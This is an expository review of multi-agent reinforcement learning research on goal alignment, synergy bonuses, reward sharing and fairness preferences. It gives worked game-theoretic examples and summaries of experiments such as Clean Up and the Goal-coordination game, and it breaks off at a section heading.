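Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor (2021), in *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence*, built a simulation in which one parameter sets how much a shared goal counts. Two agents move around a ring of 60 cells. Each has two equally attractive targets, one shared with the other agent and one of its own. Neither agent knows where it is. At each step, each agent receives a one-bit chemical signal that helps it work out its position, then stays put or moves one cell. Each can also sense its distance from its partner and the partner's last move. One agent's chemical sensor is excellent (0.99 on a scale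 from 0.01 to 0.99), and the other's is very poor (0.05).

These agents don't maximise a reward. They follow active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent adjusts its beliefs to fit what it senses and chooses actions that bring its believed position closer to its desired one. The goal-alignment parameter γ changes what it desires:

$$\text{desire} = \text{shared target} + (1 - \gamma) \times \text{private target}$$

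The preprint and the journal version of *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence* both contain a misprint in their explanation of this equation. They give γ = 0 both for an agent equally interested in the two targets and for an agent interested only in the shared one. The second value should be 1, because the private target then drops out of the equation. Both versions also use 1 for this case when they describe the simulations.

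The shared and private targets have weights of 1 and 1 − γ, so the shared target's fraction of the total weight is w = 1/(2 − γ). As γ increases from 0 to 1, w increases only from 1/2 to 1, so no value of γ makes the agents favour their private targets.

Kaufmann and colleagues compared γ = 0 with γ = 1, each with and without partner modelling. With partner modelling, the agent with the poor sensor uses its partner's moves and known targets to estimate where the partner is, then uses that estimate to work out its own position. They ran each of the four combinations 180 times, from starting points spread around the ring.

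- With neither feature, the agents went to shared and private targets about equally often, and the agent with the poor sensor was slower and less accurate.
- Partner modelling alone made that agent faster, but the choice of targets stayed even and group performance did not seem to improve.
- Goal alignment alone drew both agents towards the shared target and clearly improved group performance. However, the agent with the poor sensor reached its goal more slowly than with partner modelling alone.
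- The two features together gave the best group performance, and the agent with the poor sensor settled on a single target.

These results are weaker evidence for a collective weight than they may appear. The group measure improves as agents get closer to the shared target, so removing the private targets was almost certain to raise it. Setting γ to 1 also leaves agents no personal goal to trade off. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that abilities such as goal alignment help only at a "goldilocks" level, but they tested γ only at its two end points, and the higher one gave the better group result.

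γ is also not quite a synergy bonus, because the shared target is equally attractive whether or not the partner goes there, and the researchers decide in advance which target is shared. They describe the simulations as exploratory and note that alignment could hurt, for example if the agents already shared all their targets.

### When one number is too few

With a single weight, all agents make the same trade-off. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) gives every player its own weight and treats a common weight as a special case, and Durugkar and colleagues also allow one weight per agent. In the two-goal game, giving the agents different bonuses can leave a single equilibrium, just as different value gaps can. If agent 1 gets 3 for a match and agent 2 gets 1, both end up choosing B.

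An equilibrium still exists when agents have separate bonuses, as long as each agent values all its partners equally. Dividing an agent's whole reward by its own bonus doesn't change its choices, and it turns the bonus into 1. Doing this for every agent produces a game with a common bonus and rescaled personal values, so the earlier proof applies.

Wang and colleagues' *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which identical weights cause the problem. Two self-driving cars meet at a junction without signals. They may crash if both put most of their weight on speed, or both wait if they put it on safety. It works better if one car favours safety and the other speed. The paper's method trains a planner to set each agent's weights from what that agent observes, and adds an incentive for the agents' weights to differ.

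Its theory guarantees that such differences speed up the team's improvement if each agent puts extra weight on the objectives where its own progress helps the team most, but not otherwise. The planner learns how to weigh speed against safety, but the training rule still has a separate parameter for how much all the individual objectives count relative to the team's reward.

Results from experiments on mixed populations are less clear. McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents on two apple-gathering games. In one, agents must avoid stripping a patch bare, and in the other, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a river. In the patch game, populations in which every agent had an angle of 90° earned the most, about 1,553 on average, against 1,168 for the best mixed populations, whose angles averaged 75°. In the river game, the mixed populations earned more, with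 1,939 against 564 for the uniform ones.

The researchers did not train a uniform population at 75°, so the river result could come from the lower average angle, the variety, or both. At 45°, where they trained both kinds, the mixed populations did slightly better in both games, but the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

Some partners may also matter more than others. A delivery robot may need to match the goal of a robot it shares a lift with far more than that of one in another building. Setting a separate bonus for each pair takes 6 parameters for four agents and 4,950 for a hundred, or twice as many if the two agents in a pair can value the match differently. If they can, an equilibrium may not exist, as with the one-way networks described earlier.

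Each additional concern adds another parameter. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) weights an agent's own reward and the reward of others separately, and combines them with a preference for fairness. Multiplying the whole objective by a positive constant doesn't change which behavior is best, so the two weights amount to one free parameter, their ratio, and the fairness term adds a second.

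Finally, the weight may change over time, and its latest value may not be enough to predict behaviour. The stable split from the previous section had seven agents on A, four on B and a bonus of 0.5. If the designer raises the bonus to 0.6, an agent on B needs a surplus of only 3.3 to switch. The surplus is 4, so all four move to A. When the bonus returns to 0.5, they stay on A, because each now has ten partners there and none on B.

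Wang and colleagues prove that if the weights change slowly, learning agents stay close to an equilibrium that moves with them. But the result assumes that the equilibrium moves smoothly, so it doesn't cover a jump like this one, where the old equilibrium disappears.

There is also a case for using only one parameter. Willis and colleagues describe schemes in which agents make gifts during the game, trade stakes in one another's rewards or sign contracts that pay for particular joint actions. They object that payments tied to actions require each agent to learn what to transfer for every joint action in every state. Agents that agree on a single share in advance don't have to learn this.

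### Inferring the weight from behaviour

If two agents keep choosing goal A, they may both like A, or one may be following the other for the bonus. To tell which, an observer needs to see how an agent's choices change with its partner's, because more observations of both choosing A would fit either explanation.

This is easiest if the agent sometimes picks the worse option. In the softmax model, a common description of noisy choice, the probability of picking A is

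$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the agent's rewards from the two goals and β measures how consistently it picks the better one. It follows that the log-odds of A, ln(P/(1 − P)), equal β times the difference in reward. For an agent that prefers A, this difference is Δ when it is alone, Δ − σ when its partner is on B and Δ + σ when its partner is on A.

Suppose the agent picks A 88% of the time when alone and 50% of the time when its partner is on B. The log-odds are about 2 in the first case and 0 in the second. So βΔ ≈ 2 and Δ − σ ≈ 0, which means that the bonus is about equal to the value gap. More generally,

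$$\frac{\sigma}{\Delta} = 1 - \frac{\text{log-odds of A with the partner on B}}{\text{log-odds of A when alone}}$$

If the second figure were 27% instead of 50%, the log-odds would be about −1 and the bonus σ would be 1.5 times the gap Δ, or 3 in the two-goal game. The agent would still choose A more than a quarter of the time, even though the bonus is larger than the gap.

Choices reveal only the ratio of σ to Δ. Rewards ten times as large with a β one-tenth the size would produce the same percentages. With 100 observations in each situation, the estimated ratio in the first example could fall between roughly 0.8 and 1.2 from sampling error alone.

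The calculation also assumes that the partner's choice affects the agent only through the bonus. An agent might instead go to B because it treats its partner's choice as a sign that B is good, or because something in the environment temporarily makes B attractive to both. Assigning the partner's goal at random rules out the second explanation but not the first. A partial check is to observe the agent when its partner pursues A, since the model in the first example predicts that the agent will then choose A 98% of the time.

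Villin and Dimitrakakis estimate such weights in games with many states, but for reward sharing rather than a matching bonus. They try to infer both each agent's preferences and its altruism level λ. If they observe only one group, a wrong λ can go unnoticed because a wrong estimate of the agents' preferences compensates for it. The preference estimate needed to hide the error differs between groups, so observing an agent with different partners exposes it. They prove that observing each agent in two groups can be enough to identify λ exactly, provided the groups make the game unfold differently enough.

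They tested this on randomly generated three-player games with a pool of four agents. Their best method had an error in λ of 0.352 with data from only one group and 0.024 with the same total amount of data from several groups, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. The benefit depended on the method. For another method, which assumes that the agents play a softmax equilibrium, the error fell only from 0.059 to 0.040.

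In a second test, two of three simulated chefs worked each shift and were mildly inclined to get in each other's way. The researchers used the estimated tastes to build an artificial partner with any chosen level of altruism. When the estimates used data from all three pairs, the partner was nearly as useful to the remaining chef as one built from the true tastes. When they came from an existing method that used data from only one pair, raising the partner's intended altruism did not help the chef and sometimes made things worse, because the partner was trying to satisfy the wrong tastes.

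In both tests, the simulated agents followed the reward model that the method assumes, with the same λ towards every partner. Villin and Dimitrakakis acknowledge that their measures of imperfect play may not capture human irrationality. Their model also couldn't detect a synergy bonus in the two-goal game. Agent 2 gets a personal value of 3 from B whether or not agent 1 joins it, so no level of altruism would explain why agent 1 moves to B. An estimator for synergy bonuses would need a separate term for matches.

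## How does a synergy bonus differ from sharing rewards?

In the two-goal game, a bonus above 2 can lead the agents to pursue the same goal, but sharing rewards doesn't change which goal each agent prefers. Suppose each agent adds its partner's reward, multiplied by a weight λ, to its own. If agent 2 pursues B, it earns 3 whatever agent 1 does. Agent 1 then gets 3 + 3λ from A and 1 + 3λ from B, so A is 2 points better for it however large λ is.

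Sharing matters only if an agent's choice affects its partner's reward. Suppose the synergy is real, so that the environment itself gives each agent σ when their goals match. By joining agent 2 on B, agent 1 changes its own reward from 3 to 1 + σ and its partner's from 3 to 3 + σ. It therefore joins if

$$(1 + \lambda)\,\sigma > 2$$

At σ = 1.5, selfish agents stay apart even though joining would raise their combined reward, but an agent with λ above 1/3 joins its partner. At λ = 1, an agent counts both rewards equally, so it joins exactly when joining raises the combined reward, which happens when σ exceeds 1.

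This makes sharing safer than a bonus if the designer doesn't know how large the real synergy is. If it is only 0.5, agents with λ = 1 pursue different goals and earn 6 in total. If the designer instead added a bonus of 2, the agents could settle on the same goal, and their real total would fall to 5. Sharing loses this advantage if an agent cares much more about its partner than about itself. At λ = 4, agent 1 would give up 1.5 of its own reward to raise its partner's by 0.5. For this reason, Peysakhovich and Lerer mostly consider agents that give their partner's reward no more weight than their own.

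Full sharing also removes the conflict over which goal to choose. With a real synergy of 3 and λ = 1, each agent gets 10 whether both are on A or both are on B, so neither loses by being the one to switch. But both could switch at the same moment and still end up on different goals. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) point out that when all agents share the same proportion of their rewards, a symmetric game stays symmetric. Sharing therefore gives them no way to choose between several equally good outcomes.

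### Sharing in the stag hunt

In the stag hunt, one hunter's choice can make a large difference to the other. If the partner is hunting stag, an agent that joins in raises the partner's reward from 0 to 4. Suppose both agents maximise the average of their two rewards, and the partner hunts stag with probability $p$. Hunting stag is then worth 4 if the partner does the same and (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5 if it doesn't. Hunting hare is worth 1.5 if the partner hunts stag and 3 if it hunts hare. Stag is better if

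$$4p + 1.5(1-p) > 1.5p + 3(1-p), \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{3}{8}$$

Selfish agents need $p$ to be above 3/4, twice as high. For other weights, the threshold is 3/(4 + 4λ), the same as with a bonus of 4λ for hunting stag together. To set that bonus, a designer must know that stag is the goal to reward. A bonus for any match doesn't require this knowledge, but the threshold stays above 1/2. Sharing doesn't require it either, and it lowers the threshold below 1/2 when λ is above 1/2.

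Even so, both agents hunting hare remains an equilibrium for every λ, because an agent that switches to stag alone loses 3 and its partner gains nothing.

Peysakhovich and Lerer study how sharing affects which equilibrium agents reach. In their model, each agent has a belief about how likely its partner is to hunt stag. It makes the best choice given that belief, then updates the belief after seeing what its partner did. If both beliefs start above the agents' thresholds, both agents hunt stag and grow more confident. If both start below, they settle on hare. Otherwise, the result depends on how fast each agent learns. The table applies this model to the stag hunt used here, assuming that every pair of starting beliefs is equally likely.

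| Agents | Always reach stag | Always reach hare | Depends on learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 6% | 56% | 38% |
| One shares fully (λ = 1) | 16% | 28% | 56% |
| Both share fully | 39% | 14% | 47% |

The range of starting strategies from which the agents learn to hunt stag provably grows as either agent gives more weight to its partner's reward. A designer who controls only one agent can therefore raise that agent's own long-run reward by making it give weight to its partner's reward.

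In experiments with learning agents, making one of two agents prosocial (giving its partner's reward the same weight as its own) worked almost as well as making both prosocial. In groups of five, the result depended on which agents were connected. One prosocial agent at the centre of a star-shaped network greatly improved the group's chances of hunting together, but a single prosocial agent had little influence when all five were connected to each other.

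Sharing rewards failed in a "weak-link" game, where each of five agents chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and the lowest effort determines the group's success. Even when all five agents were prosocial, they coordinated poorly. An agent that raises its effort alone lowers its own reward without raising the minimum. This benefits nobody, so even a prosocial agent has no reason to go first.

Sharing can also make learning harder. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that if an agent barely affects its partner, the partner's reward mostly adds noise to the agent's learning signal. They also warn that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma, where selfish behaviour benefits the individual but harms the group.

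### How much do agents have to share?

The public goods game is a standard example of a social dilemma. Each of $n$ players has 1 unit and can put it in a common fund. The fund multiplies contributions by $k$ and divides the result equally among all players. With four players and $k = 2$, a player that contributes 1 unit gets back only 0.5, so selfish players contribute nothing. If everyone contributed, each would end up with 2 units instead of 1.

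Suppose each player keeps a share $s$ of its reward and spreads the rest equally over the other players. Contributing changes a player's own reward by k/n − 1 and raises every other player's reward by k/n. The player receives a fraction (1 − s)/(n − 1) of the reward of each of its n − 1 partners. Its total gain is

$$s\left(\frac{k}{n} - 1\right) + (1-s)\frac{k}{n} = \frac{k}{n} - s$$

A player therefore contributes if s < k/n. With four players (n = 4) and a multiplier of two (k = 2), each player has to give away more than half of its reward. With twenty players and the same multiplier, each has to give away more than 90%.

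In this game, sharing rewards makes contributing the better choice whatever the others do, while the effect of a synergy bonus depends on what they do. If each match is worth σ and everyone contributes, a player that stops contributing saves 0.5 but loses 3σ, so a bonus above 1/6 is enough to keep everyone contributing. But when nobody contributes, a player that starts would lose both 0.5 and its 3σ, so the bonus also makes it harder to stop free-riding.

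Willis and colleagues define a game's "self-interest level" as the largest share that agents can keep while this is true. It is 1/2 in the four-player example. In a social dilemma, as they define it, each act of cooperation raises the group's total reward. The level is therefore at least 1/n in any social dilemma, because at s = 1/n every agent receives the group's average reward, which is a team reward.

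In Willis and colleagues' version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent can take 1 for itself or give 3 to its partner. If each agent keeps a share s of its own reward and passes the rest to its partner, it gives when 3(1 − s) > s, so agents cooperate when s is below 3/4. With three agents in a ring, each able to give 3 to the next, equal sharing lowers this threshold to 3/5, because half of what an agent passes on goes to an agent that can't help it. If each agent instead shares only with the one that can help it, the threshold returns to 3/4. Willis and colleagues provide a method for finding such targeted arrangements, but the number of cases it has to check grows exponentially with the number of agents.

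They also report a level of 2/3 for a stag hunt, but that result doesn't apply to the stag hunt used here. In their version, a lone hare hunter gets 3, while two hare hunters get only 1 each. If both are hunting hare, an agent that switches to stag loses 1 but raises its partner's reward by 2, which gives a sharing agent a reason to switch first. In the version used here, a hare hunter gets 3 whatever its partner does.

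These calculations assume that the agents have already agreed to share. *The Sharer's Dilemma in Collective Adaptive Systems of Self-Interested Agents* (Belzner, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) simulated markets in which agents chose how much to give away. Groups with more sharers earned more in total, but within a group, agents that refused to share earned more than those that shared, so agreeing to share was itself a social dilemma. A designer who sets every agent's reward can avoid this problem, but separate owners may not accept the arrangement.

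Belzner and colleagues also describe a game in which a synergy bonus would do harm. A yellow agent and a blue agent can each reach for a coin, and if both do, a random draw decides who gets it. A blue coin is worth 2 to the blue agent and 1 to the yellow one, so if both reach for it, they get 1.5 between them on average. If yellow leaves it alone, blue gets 2 and can give 1 to yellow, which leaves both at least as well off as if they had competed. A bonus for pursuing the same coin would reward the agents for a choice that lowers their combined total.

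### The self-interest level in learned games

In a game with many steps, an agent has too many possible strategies to compare by hand, so Willis and colleagues estimated the level by experiment. They trained selfish agents, starting with one and gradually adding more, then lowered $s$ in steps as training continued. Their estimate is the largest $s$ at which the group's reward was not statistically worse than the best they observed. This test is demanding because agents that start out selfish have to unlearn habits that worked for them.

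The experiments used five training runs for each of three games. In Commons Harvest, seven agents eat apples from patches that regrow only while some apples remain. Selfish agents stripped the patches bare. The group's average reward was 295 at s = 0.33 and 540 at s = 0.29, so the estimated level of s lies between 0.29 and 0.33. At s = 0.29, an agent gives each partner's reward about 40% as much weight as its own.

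In Clean Up, the river game that McKee and colleagues also used, seven agents earned 4,173 in total at s = 0.29 and 4,613 at s = 0.25, and the researchers put the level between 0.25 and 0.29. This estimate is less certain because they treated the difference as real at a p-value of 0.06. The usual cut-off of 0.05 would have put the level between 0.29 and 0.33.

In the third game, Externality Mushrooms, sharing rewards slightly lowered the group's reward. Some mushrooms benefit everyone, while others benefit only the agent that eats them, so individual interests seem to conflict with the group's. But sharing had no conflict to resolve, because eating a mushroom makes more of its kind grow, and even a selfish agent gains in the long run from choosing the ones that benefit everyone.

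In Commons Harvest and Clean Up, new agents trained at the estimated level earned more than agents trained on a full team reward. Willis and colleagues suggest that an agent learns more easily which of its actions were useful when more of its reward depends on its own actions. This is a reason to share no more reward than the problem requires.

### Who does the work?

In a recorded Clean Up run from the same experiments, three agents initially cleaned the river until apples appeared, then left to eat them. After training with shared rewards, one of them became a full-time cleaner. It ate no apples, and its only reward was its share of what the others earned by eating them.

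Whether this arrangement is acceptable depends on what the agents share. If the rewards are money and the other agents transfer part of theirs to the cleaner, the cleaner earns an income. If sharing is only a term in the training reward, the cleaner receives a high score but no apples. Most experiments share rewards in the second way, so they count an agent's apples separately from its training reward.

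Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that shared rewards can leave some agents with nothing. They mainly studied a reward for influencing other agents' actions, but they also trained groups of five, with each agent receiving its own reward plus η times the sum of the others' rewards. The best η was 0.85, equivalent to a collective weight of about 0.77, close to the 0.8 of a full team reward. These agents scored highly as a group in Cleanup, the same river game. But across all the settings the researchers tried, no solution with a group score above 20 gave every agent a score above zero.

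A team reward doesn't discourage an agent from contributing nothing. If five agents collect 1,000 apples, the team reward is the same whether each collects 200 or four collect 250 each and the fifth collects none. In the apple-harvesting game, an agent that failed to learn could raise the group's total, because it left more apples to regrow. Jaques and colleagues excluded runs with such an agent from their main results.

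McKee and colleagues found similar inequality with their target angles, which represent what psychologists call social value orientation. When all 30 agents had an angle of 90°, meaning that each agent's target was for everything to go to the others, they produced many apples, but a few agents ate most of them. Their equality scores were 0.29 in the patch game and 0.41 in the river game, on a scale from 0 (one agent gets everything) to 1 (all get the same).

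McKee and colleagues explain that somebody has to eat the apples even if every agent would rather leave them to others. Most agents worked for the group, while a few specialised in receiving the reward. Mixed populations with an average angle of 75° had equality scores of 0.76 and 0.87. In these populations, agents with higher angles cleaned more and were less likely to eat the last apple in a patch. They also tended to start cleaning while there were still apples to eat, which kept the river from becoming too polluted.

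### Adding a preference for fairness

One remedy is to make an agent's reward depend on how evenly the group divides its earnings. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* does this with a formula that economists use for combining goods. For two agents with positive rewards, and with the collective weight $w$, it is

$$u = \left((1-w)\, r_{\text{own}}^{\rho} + w\, r_{\text{other}}^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

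At ρ = 1, this is ordinary reward sharing. (In the formula, ρ = 1 removes the concern for equality, although the paper says that ρ = 0 does.) Lower values of ρ penalise unequal rewards. Suppose two agents earn 10 apples between them and w = 0.5. Ordinary sharing gives a value of 5 however they divide the apples. At ρ = 0.5, an equal split still gives 5, but a split of 8 and 2 gives 4.5, and a split of 10 and 0 gives 2.5.

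The researchers tested this on a two-agent version of Cleanup in which half of all attempts to clean failed. They used w = 0.7 and ρ = 0.2, and counted an agent as a cleaner if it cleaned at least 50 times in 1,000 steps. Both agents became cleaners in nine of ten training runs. When each agent instead received the average of the two rewards, all ten runs ended with one agent cleaning and the other relying on its work.

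The fairness agents also collected more apples, about 0.31 per step compared with 0.18, while cleaning almost the same amount. In the ordinary game, where cleaning always works, both became cleaners in six of ten runs.

This comparison changes both the collective weight w and the fairness setting ρ, since averaging the rewards sets w to 0.5. Testing each separately helps to distinguish their effects. Increasing w made the agents clean more, but at very high values they split both the work and the apples much less equally. Lowering ρ had little effect on total cleaning but divided it more evenly. In the harvesting game, where agents mainly need to hold back, giving weight to the other agent's reward prevented overharvesting, while fairness made little difference except at an extreme setting.

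### Sharing without seeing other agents' rewards

All these methods require each agent to know the others' rewards, but a synergy bonus requires only knowledge of their goals, which may be easier to observe. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) proposes a way to share rewards without knowing the others' rewards. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does, then applies the same prediction to what another agent sees and does to estimate the reward it would have received in the other's place.

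They tested this in three games, including Escape Room, where an agent loses 1 for pulling a lever that lets others leave through a door and earn 10. With five agents, the door opens only if three pull at once, so the best possible total is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17. Selfish agents never learned to pull the lever and earned nothing. The other agents reached 17, whether they used predicted rewards or saw the true ones.

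The game combines a social dilemma with a coordination problem. If two agents are already pulling and two are waiting at the door, a third puller loses 1 and brings the others 20 in total. With equal sharing, it pulls if it keeps less than 5/6 of its reward. A lone puller's effort is wasted, so no amount of sharing makes pulling alone worthwhile.

In Clean Up with five agents, the researchers compared simple benevolence, which adds the others' average reward to an agent's own, with inequity aversion, which penalises an agent for earning more or less than the others. Benevolent agents that saw the true rewards produced the most apples (1,530), but the poorest agent got none, and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning.

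Inequity-averse agents that used predicted rewards produced about 12% fewer apples, but each ate about a fifth of them and did about a fifth of the cleaning. The poorest agent therefore gained far more than the group lost. The agents had to predict future rewards because otherwise an agent that had just cleaned the river looked worse off than one that had just eaten, even though apples were about to grow for both.

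Mohamed and colleagues found two situations in which inequity aversion failed badly. In Commons Harvest, agents can fire a beam that takes 50 points from the target. Agents that were penalized for earning less than others and had access to the true rewards either almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another, and the group's total fell to −1,935. When agents could see only part of the map, predictions of future reward became misleading. Inequity-averse agents that relied on these predictions stopped cooperating, while benevolent agents that used them to adjust their learning updates continued to cooperate.

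Predicting another agent's reward from one's own works best when both value the same things. In the two-goal game, agent 1 would predict that agent 2 gets a reward of 1 from goal B, when it actually gets 3. This error would not affect whether agent 1 joins agent 2, because only the change in agent 2's reward matters, and both the predicted and actual changes are σ. But if only agent 2 benefited from their pursuing the same goal, agent 1 would have no experience of that benefit to predict it from.

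### Choosing between the designs

The choice between sharing rewards and adding a synergy bonus depends mainly on whether any agent's reward already includes the benefit of cooperation. Sharing can pass a benefit from one agent to another only if some agent is already rewarded for it, while a synergy bonus can reward agents for a benefit that none of their rewards include, such as a user's convenience.

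| Problem | Suitable design | What it may leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Agents should agree on a goal, but their rewards omit the benefit | Synergy bonus | Which goal they choose |
| An agent's choice helps or harms others | Reward sharing | Who does the work, and who moves first |
| A few agents bear most of the cost | Reward sharing with a fairness preference | Possible loss of total output |

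A fairness preference can't replace the other two designs, since agents that all earn nothing are perfectly equal. It also doesn't ensure that agents take turns. In every successful group in Escape Room, the same agents took the penalty for pulling the lever until Mohamed and colleagues gave the agents a record of who had been ahead in earlier episodes. The agents then shared the penalty more evenly, but the group earned only about a quarter of the best possible total because the agents had no signal for whose turn it was.

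## Can learning agents find a shared goal by themselves?

The calculations so far assume that agents know the reward for each combination of choices, but a learning agent has to discover these rewards by trying different choices. If the agents never succeed together during training, a bonus or shared reward for joint success can't influence what they learn, however large it is.

### How often agents match by chance

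Suppose $n$ agents each pick one of $m$ goals at random. Whatever the first agent picks, each of the others has a 1/m chance of picking the same goal. The probability that they all match is therefore

$$\left(\frac{1}{m}\right)^{n-1} = \frac{1}{m^{\,n-1}}$$

| Number of goals | 2 agents | 3 agents | 5 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 16 |
| 6 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 36 | 1 in 1,296 |
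| 21 | 1 in 21 | 1 in 441 | 1 in 194,481 |

Joint success is even rarer if the goal also takes skill. If two untrained agents with 21 goals succeed in 1% of the episodes where their goals match, they succeed together about once in 2,100 episodes.

Agents receive a bonus for each matching partner much more often than a reward that requires everyone to match. With eleven agents and 21 goals, an agent matches at least one of its ten partners 39% of the time, while all eleven match about once in 17 trillion episodes.

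But receiving the bonus doesn't always teach an agent anything. If its partner picks at random, every goal has the same chance of matching, so the bonus adds σ/m to each goal's average reward and doesn't change which is best. In the two-goal game with σ = 3, agent 1's average reward is initially 4.5 for A and 2.5 for B. Each agent therefore starts by learning to pick its own favourite, which makes matches rarer. Once both pick their favourites 90% of the time, they match in only 18% of episodes.

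By then, however, the partner has become predictable. Agent 1 now gets 3.3 on average from A and 3.7 from B, so it can learn to switch from its occasional visits to B. This works because agents in that game only have to pick a goal. In a harder task, an agent that occasionally tries its partner's goal may fail because it hasn't practised that goal.

Joint success is easier to learn if somebody else sets the goal, because agents that choose their own goals must also find a way to choose the same one. In *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration*, Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues (2025) gave every agent in a team the same goal, such as a state in which all opponents in a StarCraft battle are defeated. Even when the team fails, their method uses the agents' actions as an example of how to reach the state they ended up in. This teaches the agents how to reach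 different states, including ones closer to the real goal. In four environments, this was the only method tested that ever earned a reward, and in a fifth it almost tripled the win rate.

### An early study of agents with different tastes

Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, studied this problem in a game where even partial agreement increased agents' rewards. The game had 24 agents and 685 berry plants in five colours. An agent received a reward of 2 for eating a ripe berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other ripe berry. It could also spend time changing the colour of unripe berries. The rate at which berries of a colour ripened rose more than proportionally with the number of plants of that colour.

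This is a real synergy, because everyone can eat more if most plants have the same colour. An agent that gives up its favourite colour loses half the value of each berry, so it benefits if it can eat more than twice as many. The researchers point out that with two groups and two colours, the game has the same strategic structure as the Battle of the Sexes.

When all the plants started yellow, agents with four different favourite colours learned to leave them alone, and the group ate as much as possible. When the five colours started equally common, even agents with the same favourite colour only got about 58% of the plants to one colour. More planting would have helped everyone, but each agent did better by eating and leaving the planting to others.

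Four equal groups with different tastes had more trouble getting started. They kept replanting the berries in competing colours, so no colour became much more common than the others. In the runs that did well, most agents shared a taste, although this didn't guarantee success.

In a longer run, the groups had 11, 5, 4 and 4 members, and each began by planting its own favourite colour. One of the smaller groups then switched to red, the largest group's favourite, and another followed later. Each agent learned separately and only from its own rewards, which included no bonus for agreeing. Runs with other random starting points gave similar results.

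Strength of preference and brightness mattered as well as group size. A group of 8 with a very strong preference could shift the berries towards its colour despite opposition from a group of 16 with a mild one. When four groups were equal in size, the brightest colour won, although brightness had no effect on the reward.

The agents in Köster and colleagues' study started with random neural networks and learned by gradually reinforcing what had worked, without planning ahead. They could therefore build a convention over many episodes but not change it quickly. When the researchers varied the mix of tastes from one episode to the next, the agents didn't learn to adopt the colour that suited the current majority.

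### The Goal-coordination game

Partial agreement on a goal often earns no reward. Nisioti and colleagues put two agents in a room with six landmarks on its walls. Each of the 6 individual goals requires one agent to reach a given landmark, and each of the 15 cooperative goals requires the agents to reach two given landmarks, one each. During training, each agent picks its own goal at random and doesn't see its partner's. An agent receives a reward of 1 for achieving a cooperative goal and 0.5 for an individual one. In tests, the researchers give both agents the same goal.

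If both agents pick their goals independently, they pursue the same cooperative goal in only 15 of 441 episodes, or 3.4%. Other combinations can still let one agent succeed. For example, if one agent wants the white and purple landmarks and its partner wants only the white one, the first can succeed by going to purple. But for any cooperative goal, 10 of the partner's 21 possible goals involve neither of its landmarks. So in nearly half of the episodes where an agent has a cooperative goal, it can succeed only if its partner happens to go to the right landmark.

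To measure how much this matters, Nisioti and colleagues controlled how often the agents trained on the same goal. They gave both agents the same goal in a chosen share of episodes and let each agent pick its own in the rest.

| Training method | Average reward in tests |
|---|---|
| Agents always pick independently | 0.828 |
| Same goal supplied in half of episodes | 0.913 |
| Same goal supplied in every episode | 0.917 |
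| Goal-coordination game | 0.914 |

Giving the agents a shared goal half the time worked almost as well as always giving them one. They apparently needed enough practice together, but more alignment beyond that added little. Most of the difference came from the cooperative goals.

The Goal-coordination game gets close to the best result without anyone supplying the goals. Each agent keeps a table with a row for every goal and a column for each of 30 messages, which have no meaning at first. A cell holds the average reward the agent has received when it combined that goal with that message. Each episode then proceeds as follows:

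1. A random draw makes one agent the leader and the other the follower.
2. The leader picks a goal at random, then chooses a message that has worked well for that goal.
3. The follower receives the message and chooses a goal that has worked well with it.
4. Both agents act, and each receives a reward only for its own goal.
5. After a batch of episodes, each agent updates its table and its policy.

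The agents learn to match goals even though neither is rewarded for matching itself. Suppose there are two cooperative goals, X and Y, and two messages, and the agents already know how to achieve either goal together. By chance, the leader has sent message 1 in 60% of episodes with goal X and 40% of episodes with goal Y. A follower that hears message 1 then earns 0.6 on average by choosing X and 0.4 by choosing Y, so it learns to choose X. Message 1 now works for the leader only when its goal is X, so the leader starts using message 2 for Y. This makes both messages more reliable, and the small initial difference grows into a shared code.

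Without a bonus, the same process wouldn't lead agents to match goals in the two-goal game, because neither agent gains anything from its partner's choice. The messages help agents find a benefit that already exists in their rewards. They also let agents coordinate even if they describe goals differently, so robots from different manufacturers could use them.

Learning was slower at first than with supplied goals, because the agents must learn the code and the skills at the same time, and a correct message earns no reward if they can't yet achieve the goal. With only 21 messages for 21 goals, an early mistake could use up a message that another goal needed, and some goals stayed mismatched until the end of training. Having 30 messages left room to correct such mistakes. Going from three landmarks to six made learning about four times slower, but it slowed training with supplied goals just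 as much. The extra time therefore seems to go into learning more skills rather than agreeing on more goals.

### Why independent agents fell behind

Agents that picked goals independently may have done worse because they had too few chances to practise, or because they could not tell whether a failure came from a bad action or an impossible episode. To separate the two explanations, Nisioti and colleagues let each agent see both goals. These agents learned to expect little reward from incompatible goals, but they performed no better than before. The researchers conclude that the main problem was the shortage of episodes with compatible goals.

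Another experiment makes this less certain. Agents trained with a central critic, a network that receives both agents' goals, observations and actions during training and estimates how well they will do, did somewhat better than independent agents but worse than those that played the Goal-coordination game. The improvement disappeared when the agents' policies also received both goals as input. The extra input may have made the policies harder to learn, which would have hidden any benefit from clearer feedback.

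In a smaller room with three landmarks and six goals, agents that picked independently eventually caught up. This fits the matching argument, because they pursue the same cooperative goal in 1 of 12 episodes there. (One sentence in the paper says that the differences were larger in the small room, but its appendix and the rest of its argument say the opposite.)

Even when two agents have the same goal, they have to decide who goes to which landmark. They mostly solved this by specialising, with each agent learning a preferred landmark for each goal. Agents that always trained on the same goal as their partner went to their preferred landmark 92% of the time, compared with 72% for agents that picked their goals independently.

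### When matching isn't the best choice

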